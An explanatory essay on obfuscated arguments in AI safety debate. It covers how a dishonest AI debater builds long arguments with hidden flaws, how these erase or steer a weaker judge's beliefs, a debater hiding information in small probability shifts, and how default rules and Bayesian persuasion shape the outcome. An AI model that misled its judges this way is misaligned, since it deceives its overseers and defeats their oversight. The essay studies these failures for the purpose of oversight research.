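# Do obfuscated arguments in AI debate mislead the judge or only leave the judge uninformed?

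## What an obfuscated argument is, and two accounts of the harm it does

In AI safety research, debate is a procedure in which two AI systems argue against each other about a question and a weaker judge, either a person or a less capable model, decides who won. It is one response to the problem of scalable oversight. Developers train AI systems partly on people's ratings of their answers, and those ratings lose their value once the answers become too hard for the raters to check. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, suggested that a person who cannot check an answer may still be able to judge an argument about it between two systems that can. Both systems learn from the verdict, which serves as their reward. After training, a system can give the answer it would have defended without holding the debate.

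### The rules, and the hope behind them

In the simplest version, both debaters see a question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge reads the exchange and names a winner. The game is zero-sum, so neither debater has a reason to let the other's mistakes pass. Irving and colleagues let the debaters choose their answers, and both may choose the same one. More often, experimenters assign one debater (the "honest debater") to defend the correct answer and the other (the "dishonest debater") to defend a wrong one.

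The first example in "AI safety via debate" is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to assess the last statement, to which neither debater has a reply, rather than list everything that matters about Alaska and Bali.

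All of this rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical question, but a mathematical example shows why one might expect it to. Alice states how many prime numbers lie below a 300-digit number, far too many for anyone to count. She also states how many lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes the figure for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of the half-counts is false, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half in two, Bob again picks a half, and after about a thousand splits they disagree about whether one particular number is prime, which the judge can check.

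The method works if Bob knows at every split which half contains the lie. Irving and colleagues proved that if debaters have unlimited computing power, a judge with modest powers can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Real debaters have limited computing power, so one may be certain that a total is wrong without knowing which half contains the error.

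### An argument whose flaw nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano encountered obfuscated arguments when they staged debates between people over physics questions. *Debate update* describes an obfuscated argument as one whose conclusion both debaters know to be false, though neither knows which steps are bad. A few bad steps, perhaps only one, make the argument invalid, but it is too long for anyone to find them by reading through it. The honest debater can therefore reply only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of computer code that fails in a way neither its author nor its reviewer can readily identify.

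Honest and obfuscated arguments look alike to the judge. Both can be long, and a single mistake could invalidate either. In both cases, one debater says that a flaw is unlikely enough to trust the argument, and the other says that it is likely enough not to. An honest debater could resolve this by convincing the judge that the opponent would have found any flaw in the honest argument. Barnes and Christiano therefore specify that obfuscation works where the honest debater cannot do this, for instance because its confidence comes from an intuition built on many past cases, which it cannot explain to the judge.

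In Barnes and Christiano's recipe, the dishonest debater can write an argument without knowing where its flaw is, because it asserts claims it is unsure about. The debater starts from the answer it has to defend and looks for a related claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The claim has to be substantial enough to support the answer once the judge grants it, and it should sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater argues that the claim is true and that it implies the answer, then repeats the process to defend that claim. After many rounds, it has either arrived at a claim that happens to be true or collected many false claims that it can now assume, from which a false conclusion follows easily.

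Their formal-logic example shows that this can hide a single false step at any depth. Let F be a false claim that the dishonest debater has to defend. The debater picks a claim A with an even chance of being true and offers two premises, A and A ⇒ F ("if A then F"), which together prove F. Since F is false, A ⇒ F is false when A is true and true when A is false. So exactly one of the premises is false, and nobody who is unsure about A can tell which.

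The debater then has to defend the premises. To defend any claim Q, it takes a fresh even-chance claim P and offers P ⇒ Q together with (P ⇒ Q) ⇒ Q. If Q is true, both of these are true. If Q is false, one is true and the other false, and which is which depends on P. So a true premise always splits into two true ones and a false premise into one of each, and the number of false premises stays at one. With B as the fresh claim for defending A, and C for defending A ⇒ F, the possibilities after two splits are these:

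| Case | B ⇒ A | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false, B true | false | true | true | true |
| A false, B false | true | false | true | true |
| A true, C true | true | true | false | true |
| A true, C false | true | true | true | false |

The four cases are equally likely. Barnes and Christiano stop here but note that the procedure can continue to any depth. Each further split doubles the number of steps, so after ten splits the argument has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 steps, of which 1,023 are true.

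A judge who checks 20 of the 1,024 steps at random has about a 2% chance of finding the false one. An argument with no flaw would always pass this check, and an argument with one flaw would pass about 98% of the time. Passing therefore favours "no flaw" over "one flaw" by a ratio of only about 1.02, which would move a judge who began at even odds from 50% to 50.5%. The judge would have to check 922 steps to reach odds of ten to one that the argument has no flaw.

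The honest debater cannot speed up the search either. At every split it has to point to one half, as Bob did with the primes, and if it can only guess, it has one chance in 1,024 of reaching the false step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2024) derives the same problem in a mathematical model of debate. There the dishonest debater answers a long list of subquestions and gets exactly one wrong, neither side knows which, and the opponent has to check them all. Splitting up a problem is supposed to save work, and having to check every answer cancels that saving. Barnes and Christiano remark that anyone who could run so many checks could have both debaters write out their whole arguments and run a checker over them, without the elaborate debate.

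They use a well-known number, RSA-2048, to show how little the honest debater is able to say. The number has 617 digits. Its makers multiplied two large primes to get it and published the product as a challenge, and nobody has published the factors. The question for debate is whether it has any prime factors. The honest debater says that it does: a primality test classifies the number as composite, and the test is reliable because a certain lemma is true and the lemma implies that the test always identifies composites correctly. The dishonest debater says that there are no factors. It picks some number X and makes two claims, that no prime factor is smaller than X and that none is larger, with X placed so that both claims seem about equally likely to be wrong. (Strictly, both claims should be about the smaller of the two primes, since the larger one always exceeds the square root of the product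 and so gives the game away.)

The honest debater knows that one of the claims is false, because its own proof is good, but it cannot say which. If it could always tell, it could find the factor by trying one X after another and halving the range each time. The dishonest debater can likewise say that its own argument is good, so some step of the honest proof must be wrong, though it does not know which. If the judge asks for more detail, both debaters break their arguments into further steps, and every line of questioning ends at a statement that one debater calls true and the other calls very probably true. Steps of the honest proof always pass a check, and steps of the dishonest argument almost always do.

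Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat debate in practice. The honest debater might well persuade the judge that proving a primality test correct is much easier than factoring, so failing to find a mistake is much stronger evidence for the honest proof than for the dishonest argument. The arguments from their physics debates worry them more, because they could find no comparable clue there. They also point out that people have believed some incorrect mathematical proofs for years.

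### Erasure and steering

Nobody in these examples locates the flaw, but that doesn't settle what the judge ends up believing. In 2018, before the work on physics questions, Irving and colleagues wrote that if people turn out to be inadequate judges for some class of questions, one should ask whether debate fails with an admission of ignorance or with a debater successfully misleading the judge. They thought the second would be worse: "Honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous."

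Later writing has sometimes mixed the two accounts. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) describe how a developer might one day argue that a system trained by debate is safe. They write in the introduction that debaters can win with obfuscated arguments, but a few pages later they write that a dishonest debater can use them to force a draw.

Erasure is a draw, in which the judge learns nothing from the debate and keeps its prior, the probability it gave each answer beforehand. Steering is a win for the dishonest debater, in which the judge accepts whichever false answer that debater chose. If a question has two answers, only one is wrong, so steering just means that the false answer wins. With more answers, the debater also chooses which false answer wins. Suppose that a judge starts by giving four answers probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and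 10%, and that the first is correct. After erasure, the judge still favours the correct answer, whereas a debater that can steer can get the judge to accept even the 10% answer.

Erasure is mild only if the judge's prior is reasonably accurate. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) points out that when the verdict does not depend on what a system says, the system's best policy is to argue for whatever the judge already believes. Enough erased debates in training would therefore teach a system to agree with its judge, even when the judge is wrong.

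One paper can describe both a win and a draw, probably because of how the judge treats an unrefuted argument. According to Buhl and colleagues, a debater in classic protocols loses if it cannot identify a flaw in its opponent's argument. If both sides make long arguments and neither can find a flaw in the other's, the rule counts against both and they draw. If only the dishonest side makes such an argument, it wins under the same rule.

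The judge's default rule is its policy for an argument in which nobody has found a flaw: trust the argument, distrust it, or return to the prior. The rule strongly affects which harm follows, and designers have chosen different ones. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' prover-estimator debate, one system breaks a claim into subclaims and a second assigns probabilities to them. If neither can locate a flaw, the second system wins. Sam Bowman, in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, wants the judge to stay at 50-50 unless there is a fully satisfactory case for one answer, even if one debater has plainly argued better. He is content for many debates to end unresolved as long as the judge gets the resolved ones right. His rule therefore intends something close to erasure whenever the evidence is insufficient.

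Theorists discuss the same choice in terms of soundness, the property that false answers do not win, and completeness, the property that true answers can win. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, define both for a yes-or-no question on which debater A argues for "yes" and debater B for "no":

- Completeness c: if the true answer is "yes" and A follows the strategy that the protocol lays down for it, the verdict is "yes" with probability at least c, whatever B does.
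- Soundness s: if the true answer is "no" and B follows its own prescribed strategy, the verdict is "yes" with probability at most s, whatever A does.

A good protocol has c near 1 and s near 0. A judge who rejects everything has s = 0 but is useless, because c is also 0. Under erasure, the judge is equally likely to accept a true claim and a false claim that looked equally plausible beforehand. Under complete steering, A can get the judge to accept "yes" when the answer is "no", so s is close to 1.

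### Telling them apart

A wrong verdict after an obfuscated argument does not prove that the argument steered the judge, because the judge may have favoured the wrong answer all along. Researchers need to compare the judge's accuracy after the debate with baseline accuracy, which is how often the judge is right on the same questions without a debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) argues that in debate experiments generally, accuracy after a debate may reflect only what the judges already knew, unless researchers account for what the judges believed beforehand.

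Take 100 two-answer questions on which the judge, left alone, favours the right answer 60 times, and let the dishonest debater obfuscate on every one. The pure cases would look like this, with a third row for a judge whom the argument has merely confused and who tosses a coin:

| What happens | Right, of the 60 where the prior favoured the truth | Right, of the 40 where it favoured the false answer | Accuracy | Verdict when the obfuscating debater changes sides |
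|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 60 | 0 | 60% | stays the same |
| Steering | 0 | 0 | 0% | changes with the debater |
| Coin toss | about 30 | about 20 | about 50% | bears no relation to the change |

Real results will mix these effects, and overall accuracy is a poor way to tell them apart. The confused judge falls below the baseline although nobody is steering it, and steering can leave the average unchanged. If obfuscated arguments move the judge from the right answer to the wrong one in 20 debates, while honest debaters correct 20 wrong answers in other debates, accuracy stays at 60% and the outcome looks like erasure. Sorting the errors by which answer the prior favoured helps separate these cases, because erasure produces errors only where the prior favoured the wrong answer. Errors where it favoured the right answer point to confusion or steering.

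An experimenter can separate confusion from steering by running the same question twice and having the obfuscating debater defend a different answer each time. The agent score difference, which Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues designed to compare oversight methods in general, suits this test. It is log p₁ − log p₂, where p₁ is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after a system has argued for it, and p₂ is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the system has argued for that instead. In their example, p₁ is 0.8 and p₂ is 0.6, so the difference is about 0.29 and the system does better by telling the truth.

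The score difference alone does not distinguish erasure from steering. With an even prior, erasure gives 0.5 and 0.5, strong steering might give 0.9 and 0.9, and the difference is zero in both cases. The sum of the two probabilities is more useful. On a two-answer question, it equals 1 if the judge's belief is the same whichever side the system takes, and it approaches 2 if the judge believes whatever the system argues for. The test also needs debaters that behave differently from each other. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues note that when two identical debaters speak simultaneously, swapping their sides does not change the transcript the judge sees. Only one of the two should therefore obfuscate.

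Another option is to let the debater choose its own answer and count how often the judge agrees. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) uses this measure in its open debate setup. Agreement is informative mainly when the debater chose a wrong answer, since a judge who agrees with a correct one may have been persuaded by good evidence.

Questions with three or more answers allow a cleaner test, because the obfuscating debater can defend one wrong answer in the first run and another in the second, while the same opponent defends the correct answer in both. If the judge accepts whichever wrong answer the debater defends, neither the judge's prior nor the evidence for the correct answer can explain the change.

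## Theory: a judge who allows for the debaters' strategies

Economists have long studied how an interested party can influence someone who knows its motives. Their results are easiest to apply to an idealised judge that meets three conditions. Its prior is correct, in the sense that 70% of the claims it considers 70% likely are true. It knows how debaters behave, both when the truth suits them and when it doesn't. It also draws the right conclusions from what it reads. No real judge meets all three conditions fully, but obfuscation cannot on average push a judge that does below its baseline accuracy. If obfuscated arguments push real judges below theirs, the reason must be that the judges fail at least one of these conditions.

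### Why debate cannot lower this judge's accuracy

A judge who reasons correctly cannot expect a debate to move its belief in a particular direction. If it starts at 70%, it may end at 100% after half of its debates, but then it must average 40% after the other half. If it expected to finish above 70% on average, it should have started higher. The average posterior (the belief after hearing the evidence) therefore equals the prior, and Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, built an economic model of persuasion on this fact. They also showed that rational updating imposes no other limit, because some way of supplying information can produce any spread of final beliefs that averages to the prior.

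The guarantee also needs Good's theorem, named after the statistician I. J. Good, which holds that free information never lowers the expected quality of a decision. If the judge's prior probability for "yes" is μ, then without a debate it gives the likelier answer and is right with probability max(μ, 1 − μ). After a debate that moves its probability for "yes" to p, it is right with probability max(p, 1 − p). The judge could ignore the debate and be right as often as before, and it switches answers only when the other one has become likelier, so its expected accuracy can't fall. In the example above, the judge is right every time in the half of debates that end at 100%. In the half that end at 40%, it answers "no" and is right 60% of the time. Its overall accuracy rises from 70% to 80%.

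The guarantee covers the average over all questions, so the judge may still do worse on some of them. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, argue that the theorem itself may be false. In their view, the correct advice is to make one's act depend on the answer to a question, and looking at evidence first is rational only when it achieves this. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that the theorem does not extend to people with imprecise beliefs, such as a judge who can say only that a claim's probability lies between 20% and 60%. Many people would probably describe their beliefs about a hard question this way.

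For obfuscation, the most worrying assumption is that the judge knows the debaters' strategies. Suppose that 40 of 100 claims are true, and that 16 of those 40 can be supported only by long arguments. Without a debate, the judge would reject every claim and be right 60 times. Now suppose the judge believes that dishonest debaters obfuscate on only 6 of the 60 false claims, when they actually do so on all 60. It expects 22 long arguments, 16 of them for true claims, so it gives each claim with a long argument a 73% chance of being true and accepts it. It also accepts the 24 true claims with short arguments, so it accepts all 100 claims and is right only 40 times, compared with 60 without a debate. The judge could discover its mistake by noticing that it has seen 76 long arguments instead of 22, but only if it sees enough debates and keeps count.

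The judge's prior can also be wrong. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* points out that people rely on intuitions and biases that advanced AI systems may learn to exploit.

### Default rules on 100 claims

Now suppose the judge faces 100 claims, 50 true and 50 false. Thirty of the true claims have a short argument that the judge can check in full, and the other 20 have only long arguments. Long arguments are a realistic difficulty because, as Barnes and Christiano note, an honest debater who cannot justify its intuitions to the judge has to lay out the whole argument without them. The dishonest debater supports each false claim with an obfuscated argument.

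The judge accepts the 30 claims with short arguments straight away. That leaves 70 long arguments, in none of which anyone has found a flaw, and the default rule decides what happens to them:

| Default rule | True claims accepted, of 50 | False claims rejected, of 50 | Right verdicts, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the argument | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Return to the 50% prior and toss a coin | 40 | 25 | 65 (on average) |
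| Distrust the argument | 30 | 50 | 80 |

Distrust does best here, and its soundness is perfect because no false claim wins. Barnes has remarked that one can always get soundness by ignoring suspect arguments, but doing so here loses all 20 of the true claims that have only long arguments, which leaves completeness at only 0.6.

None of the three rules matches what the judge ought to believe. Of the 70 long arguments, 20 support true claims, so the judge should give a claim backed by a long argument a 20/70, or about 29%, chance of being true. The same answer comes from starting at odds of 1 to 1 and multiplying by 40%/100%, since 40% of true claims and 100% of false ones come with long arguments. This gives odds of 0.4 to 1. Staying at the prior would be right only if long arguments were equally common for true and false claims. The length of an obfuscated argument is therefore mild evidence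 against its conclusion, even though nobody can find the flaw in it.

Outright distrust is the best of the three rules when the judge gives verdicts, but it is worse than returning to the prior when the judge reports probabilities. Suppose the judge's penalty on each claim is the squared difference between its stated probability and the truth, counted as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Over the 70 long arguments, stating 29% gives a total penalty of about 14.3, and staying at the prior of 50% gives 17.5. Outright distrust, which means stating 0%, gives 20, because the judge receives the full penalty of 1 on each of the 20 true claims. Stating 100% gives 50. The difference matters in training because developers often base the debaters' rewards on the judge's stated probability.

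### When a missing proof counts against a claim

How much the judge should distrust a long argument depends on whether a debater with a true claim could have offered something better. Economists have studied the same inference about sellers who withhold information about their products. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) models a salesman who can hide any of his data about a product but cannot misreport it. Milgrom shows that if communication costs nothing and the buyer can detect that something has been withheld, the buyer should adopt "extreme skepticism" and assume that the missing information is very unfavourable. The salesman then does best to disclose everything. Sanford Grossman reached a similar result in the same year.

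Suppose, for example, that quality is a whole number from 1 to 10 and that a buyer who hears nothing assumes the average, 5.5. Every seller with a quality of 6 or more then gains by proving it. Once they do, the buyer infers that a silent seller has a quality of 5 or less, with an average of 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 prove their quality too. This continues until only the seller with a quality of 1 has nothing to gain from proving it.

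A dishonest debater makes arguments, but not ones that the judge can check. If every true claim had a short argument, Milgrom's reasoning would apply in full, and a long argument would prove that the claim was false. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, examined why company managers nevertheless withhold information that would affect their share price. In his model, the manager may have no information, and investors cannot tell whether a silent manager has none or is hiding bad news. Silence then lowers their opinion of the firm without convincing them that the news is as bad as it could be.

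The 20 truths without short arguments play the part of Dye's uninformed managers. Let q be the share of true claims that have only long arguments, and let the dishonest debater obfuscate on every false claim. The judge's correct belief on meeting a long argument is then

μq / (μq + 1 − μ).

With an even prior, this is 0% when q is 0, about 9% when q is 10%, 29% when q is 40%, and 50% when q is 100%. A complex argument is therefore strong evidence against an answer in fields where true answers nearly always have short proofs, but no evidence either way in fields where they never do. The judge needs some idea of q for the kind of question at hand, and it can't easily learn q from questions simple enough for it to check, because short arguments are most common on those.

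An opponent who has proof can remove this difficulty. *Bayesian Persuasion* has a single sender, but *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) considers two senders with opposed interests, each of whom can prove the true state of affairs at no cost. No equilibrium can then lead the receiver to the wrong action, because the sender who benefits from the truth would prove it. Debate's designers hoped for something similar, but an obfuscated argument leaves the honest debater without a proof.

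Writing out a long argument also takes effort. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) studies senders who pay either to reveal evidence or to conceal it. Each sender has a private belief and expects the other's messages to move the decision-maker towards it. An honest debater who is confident of its answer should therefore expect more evidence to help it on average, but it may also be tempted to save effort by leaving the opponent to supply that evidence.

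### Obfuscating only where the truth is unwelcome

So far the dishonest debater has defended whatever false claim it was given. Suppose instead that one system favors a particular answer. The questions are whether proposed changes to a piece of software are safe, and the system tries to get every change approved. Of 100 changes, 70 are safe. There is a short argument for the safety of 35 of these, and the other 35 need a long one. The system argues that the 30 unsafe changes are safe too, and it uses obfuscated arguments only for those.

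The judge now sees 65 long arguments, 35 of them for changes that are safe. It should put the probability that such a change is safe at 35/65, or about 54%, so it answers "yes". It also answers "yes" to the 35 changes with short arguments, and therefore approves all 100. Its accuracy is 70%, the same as without a debate, and all 30 errors are in the system's favour. Its average belief is also 70%, as it should be, because it ends at 100% in 35% of cases and at about 54% in the other 65%.

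Measured by overall accuracy, this is erasure. The judge's verdict never depends on what it reads, and Ahmed and Salow would say that looking is of no use in that situation. But the judge does much worse than it could have with an honest system. Without obfuscation, every long argument for "yes" would have been sound, and the judge could have been right 100 times. The debates would also look productive to a developer who reviewed them, because in 35 of them the judge completely verifies a true answer, and an audit of those 35 would find no errors.

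The strategy works only if enough of the safe changes come with long arguments. With 30 unsafe changes and 70 safe ones, a judge who sees a long argument will think the change is probably safe as long as more than 30 of the safe ones, about 43%, come with long arguments. If only 20 did, the judge would put the chance that such a change is safe at 40%. The judge would then reject all 50 changes with long arguments and be right about 80 of the 100 changes, so the system would do better to obfuscate less often.

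The choice of prior matters just as much. To be neutral, a protocol might tell the judge to start from 50% on every question. After a long argument, its belief that the change is safe would then be 33%, and it would reject those 65 changes. It would give 65 right verdicts, below its baseline of 70, because it ignored what it knew about the changes. But it would approve nothing unsafe, and a developer might well prefer that outcome. A better way to get it is to keep the correct prior and require more confidence before approving. If approving an unsafe change is twice as bad as rejecting a safe one, the judge should approve only when its belief exceeds two thirds. Its belief after a long argument would be 54%, so it would still reject all 65 changes, but it would have an accurate estimate of how many safe ones it was rejecting.

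### How far a debater can move a judge who knows its motives

In the software example, the system benefits from a prior that already favours its answer, but the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's best-known example has no such advantage. The prosecutor wants convictions, while the judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses what investigation to carry out and must report its full outcome honestly. With no investigation the judge would acquit everyone, and with a perfect one she would convict only the guilty 30%.

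The prosecutor can get 60% of defendants convicted. He designs an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows how the investigation works, so when she hears an incriminating result she puts the chance of guilt at exactly 50%. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts when the two verdicts are equally good. (If she didn't, the prosecutor would incriminate slightly fewer innocent people.) She acquits the other 40 defendants, certain that they are innocent.

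Her accuracy is 70%, the same as if she had acquitted everyone. But she now convicts 30 innocent people, whereas without the investigation she would have acquitted 30 guilty ones. Erasure cannot produce these wrongful convictions, because her prior favoured the right answer in those cases. A sender can therefore steer even a judge who reasons perfectly, provided that it corrects as many of her errors as it causes.

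An obfuscating debater could do much the same with 100 claims if it knows which 30 are true. It would give a long argument for each of the 30, obfuscate on 30 of the false claims, and concede the other 40. It has to concede some false claims because if it obfuscated on all 70, the judge would think a claim with a long argument had only a 30% chance of being true, and she would reject every such claim.

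Because the judge's beliefs must average to μ, there is also a limit on how often a debater can win this way. If she says "yes" only when her belief is at least t, she can say it in at most μ/t of cases, since otherwise her average belief would exceed μ. For the prosecutor, that is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. A similar limit applies to questions with more answers. Suppose a judge starts with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% for four answers and accepts the likeliest after the debate. To accept the fourth answer, she must give it at least 25%, so a debater can get her to accept it in at most 40% of such cases, although it is right in only 10%.

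The model is a worst case for the judge, even though the prosecutor must report his findings honestly and a debater can say anything. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender who can commit to honest reporting gains at least as much as he would in any other communication game. A debater who cannot make that commitment therefore has no more power over a judge of this kind than the prosecutor does.

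A debater may also care about something other than the verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analyse a protocol in which one debater states a probability at each step of a computation and the other may challenge it. The judge allows a small margin of error when it checks a challenge, so the first debater can shift its probabilities slightly according to a hidden fact that is not under debate, and these shifts do not affect whether it wins. Each shift conveys very little, but the total information conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Even when the verdict is correct, the debater has some freedom to choose what else the judge learns. Holland and colleagues propose having the opponent look for shifts that persist over several rounds, which reduces this freedom but does not remove it.

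### A model in which debate reveals nothing

Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2024), in *Constructive versus toxic argumentation in debates*, give the clearest theoretical case for erasure. In their model, an accuser and a respondent compete for the support of an audience, which wants to base its support on a fact it cannot observe. The accuser chooses how to inform the audience about this fact, and the respondent sees that choice before responding. In a "constructive" debate, the respondent can only add information to the accuser's message. In a "toxic" debate, it can only garble the message, and the audience hears only the garbled version.

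They prove that when the contest is zero-sum, the constructive debate reveals the fact completely and the toxic debate reveals nothing. In the toxic debate, either party can keep the audience uninformed, because the accuser can say nothing of substance and the respondent can garble whatever the accuser says. So neither party will accept an outcome that is worse for it than an uninformed audience. In a zero-sum contest, any outcome that is better for one party is worse for the other, so both must end up exactly as well off as they would with an uninformed audience. A debate that reveals nothing achieves this, and under some further assumptions about preferences, it is the only equilibrium. The proof does not depend on the prior, so the result holds however strongly the audience favours one side at the start.

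AI debate is usually zero-sum too, but it differs from the model in other ways. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk's parties commit to their strategies before anyone knows the facts, like politicians who prepare scripts and line up experts and cannot improvise on the day. An AI debater's weights are also fixed before it sees the question, but training has rewarded it for winning one debate at a time. A respondent trained this way has no reason to garble the accuser's evidence when that evidence favours it, so it will garble only evidence that hurts it. A judge who knows this can treat garbling as Milgrom's buyer treats silence. Without commitment, the debate may therefore reveal a good deal.

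The audience in the model also knows both parties' strategies and updates its beliefs by Bayes's rule, which would be hard for a human rater. It never sees the accuser's original message, whereas the judge in an AI debate reads what both sides write. A dishonest debater can bury a short, checkable argument under a long reply, but can't delete it. So the theorem fits best when the honest debater has no such argument.

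The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats the general question as open. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of its research agenda, asks how strategic disclosure affects debate and under what assumptions debate fails, and it suggests the models of Milgrom and of Kamenica and Gentzkow as tools. It also notes that, unlike in most of economics, training can change what an AI sender wants in response to what it has said, and a system that knows this may choose its words partly to avoid being changed.

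### Bowman's 50-50 rule

To use the correct belief of 29% or 54%, a judge has to know how often debaters obfuscate and how often true answers need long arguments. The 50-50 rule that Bowman proposes in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* doesn't require this knowledge, because the judge only has to decide whether the case for one answer is fully satisfactory. On the 100 claims used to compare default rules, his judge would accept the 30 with short arguments and leave the other 70 undecided. This judge would fail to accept the same 20 true claims as a distrustful judge, but would not declare them false.

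In Kamenica and Gentzkow's terms, Bowman is raising t, the belief at which the judge gives a verdict. With a prior of 30% and t at 50%, a debater can win 60 debates in 100, half of them wrongly. With t at 90%, the debater can win at most 33, about 3 of them wrongly. With t at 99%, the debater can wrongly win fewer than one in 100. These figures assume that the judge's confidence is accurate, and Bowman worries that it may not be, because human judgment may have blind spots that no amount of training removes.

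The rule can also reward obfuscation. In Bowman's set-up, the debaters' rewards follow the judge's confidence, so if the judge is 75% sure of an answer, the debater defending it gets a small reward and the other a small penalty. At 50-50, neither gets anything. A dishonest debater who would otherwise lose can therefore obfuscate and secure a draw, whereas a judge who gave its answer a 29% chance of being right would penalise it. But a draw also protects an honest debater whose only argument for a true claim is long. Whether Bowman's rule encourages obfuscation on balance depends on how often honest debaters are in that position.

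Staying at 50-50 also differs from returning to the prior, unless the prior was 50-50. A judge who thought a claim was 70% likely before the debate would be setting that knowledge aside. This does little harm if everyone reads "50-50" as "unresolved" and decides the matter by other means, but it does more if a training process uses the figure as the judge's actual probability.

Bowman expects the judge to check the sources and the logic rather than rely on the opposing debater to catch every flaw. He thinks a successful case will often be close to a proof, so the method takes a lot of resources. He also accepts that it cannot work where even the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any human judge, for instance because it must cover exponentially many cases. Irving and colleagues had designed debate with such questions in mind.

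## Theory: a judge who takes arguments at face value, and the questions on which it can be misled

Most readers, unlike the judge in the last section, take the facts they are given at face value. If someone tells them that a drug cured five patients, they think about those five and seldom ask how many others the speaker could have mentioned. Such a reader can understand every fact correctly and still form a false belief, because someone with an interest in the outcome chose the facts. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) presents a mathematical model of debate with this kind of judge. In the model, the type of question largely determines whether the judge learns nothing or comes to believe something false.

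### Feature debate

Kovařík and Carey call their model feature debate. A world is a long list of facts, or "features", and the answer to a question depends on some of them. Both debaters can see the whole list. They state their answers at the same time and then take turns revealing one feature at a time, until each has revealed N. The judge works out the probability of "yes" from the features it has seen, and the debater whose answer is closer to that probability gains what the other loses. The judge can check any single feature, so a debater would not benefit from lying about one. Kovařík and Carey therefore assume that everything the debaters reveal is true.

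The judge has a correct prior and applies Bayes's rule correctly to each feature. Its one mistake is to treat the features as if they had turned up by chance, when a debater chose them. It therefore meets two of the three conditions that protected the judge in the last section, but not the third, knowing how debaters behave.

Nobody obfuscates in the strict sense here, because the debaters can see everything and would find any flaw. But the limit on the debate's length has a similar effect, since the judge cannot see all of a case that rests on too many facts. Kovařík and Carey prove that the truth wins if the answer depends on at most N features, the number that either debater can reveal without the other's help. With N + 1 features, the guarantee fails.

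### Parity, conjunctions and distractions

Suppose ten switches control a lamp, which is on if an odd number of them are up. Each switch is equally likely to be up or down, and each debater has five turns. The honest debater can reveal only five switches, and the other can spend its turns on irrelevant facts. Seeing even nine switches would not help the judge, because the tenth is equally likely to make the total odd or even. The judge's belief therefore stays at exactly 50%, which is erasure. Questions that depend on whether a count is odd or even are called parity questions.

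A debater can also steer the judge on the same kind of question if the prior is skewed. Suppose there are twenty switches, each of which is up only 1% of the time, and all twenty happen to be up, so the lamp is off. The judge starts with a 17% belief that the lamp is on. When a debater reveals that one switch is up, this belief rises to 84%, because the judge expects all the others to be down. Revealing a second switch lowers it to 15%. After nine switches it is 90%, and after ten it is 9%. Whoever speaks last can always choose whether to reveal one more switch, and so wins whichever answer they are defending.

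If a coin toss decides who speaks last, the dishonest debater wins half of these debates. A researcher who recorded only the verdicts would think the judge was confused and guessing. A judge with a correct prior would almost never see twenty raised switches, and Kovařík and Carey acknowledge that these are worst cases. They add that such behaviour might become normal if the judge's prior were wrong, for instance if it thought software errors were rare when they were common.

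For a conjunction, a claim that is true only if several facts are all true, the judge's prior determines the outcome. Suppose a claim requires ten facts, all of them true, but the judge initially gives each an even chance. The judge then starts with a probability of 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1%, that the claim is true. The honest debater has five turns and reveals one fact in each, which raises the probability to 1 in 32, or about 3%. The judge is now about thirty times more confident in the true answer but still rejects it. If the judge had initially given each fact a 95% chance, the same five facts would have raised the probability from about 60% to 77%, and the judge would have accepted the claim.

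A false conjunction is much easier for the honest debater to handle, because revealing one false conjunct is enough to refute it. Conjunctions therefore threaten completeness but not soundness. A true conjunction loses because the prior was against it and the debate was too short, so the judge reaches the same verdict as under erasure, despite having learned something.

Real debaters can also make high-level claims, which feature debate leaves out and which Kovařík and Carey consider critical to the success of debate. An honest debater could say that all ten facts hold and challenge its opponent to name one that doesn't. If the opponent can't, the judge may accept the claim without seeing all ten. But this inference assumes that the opponent would have found a false one if there were one. With obfuscated arguments, the judge can't assume this and has to check the facts one at a time.

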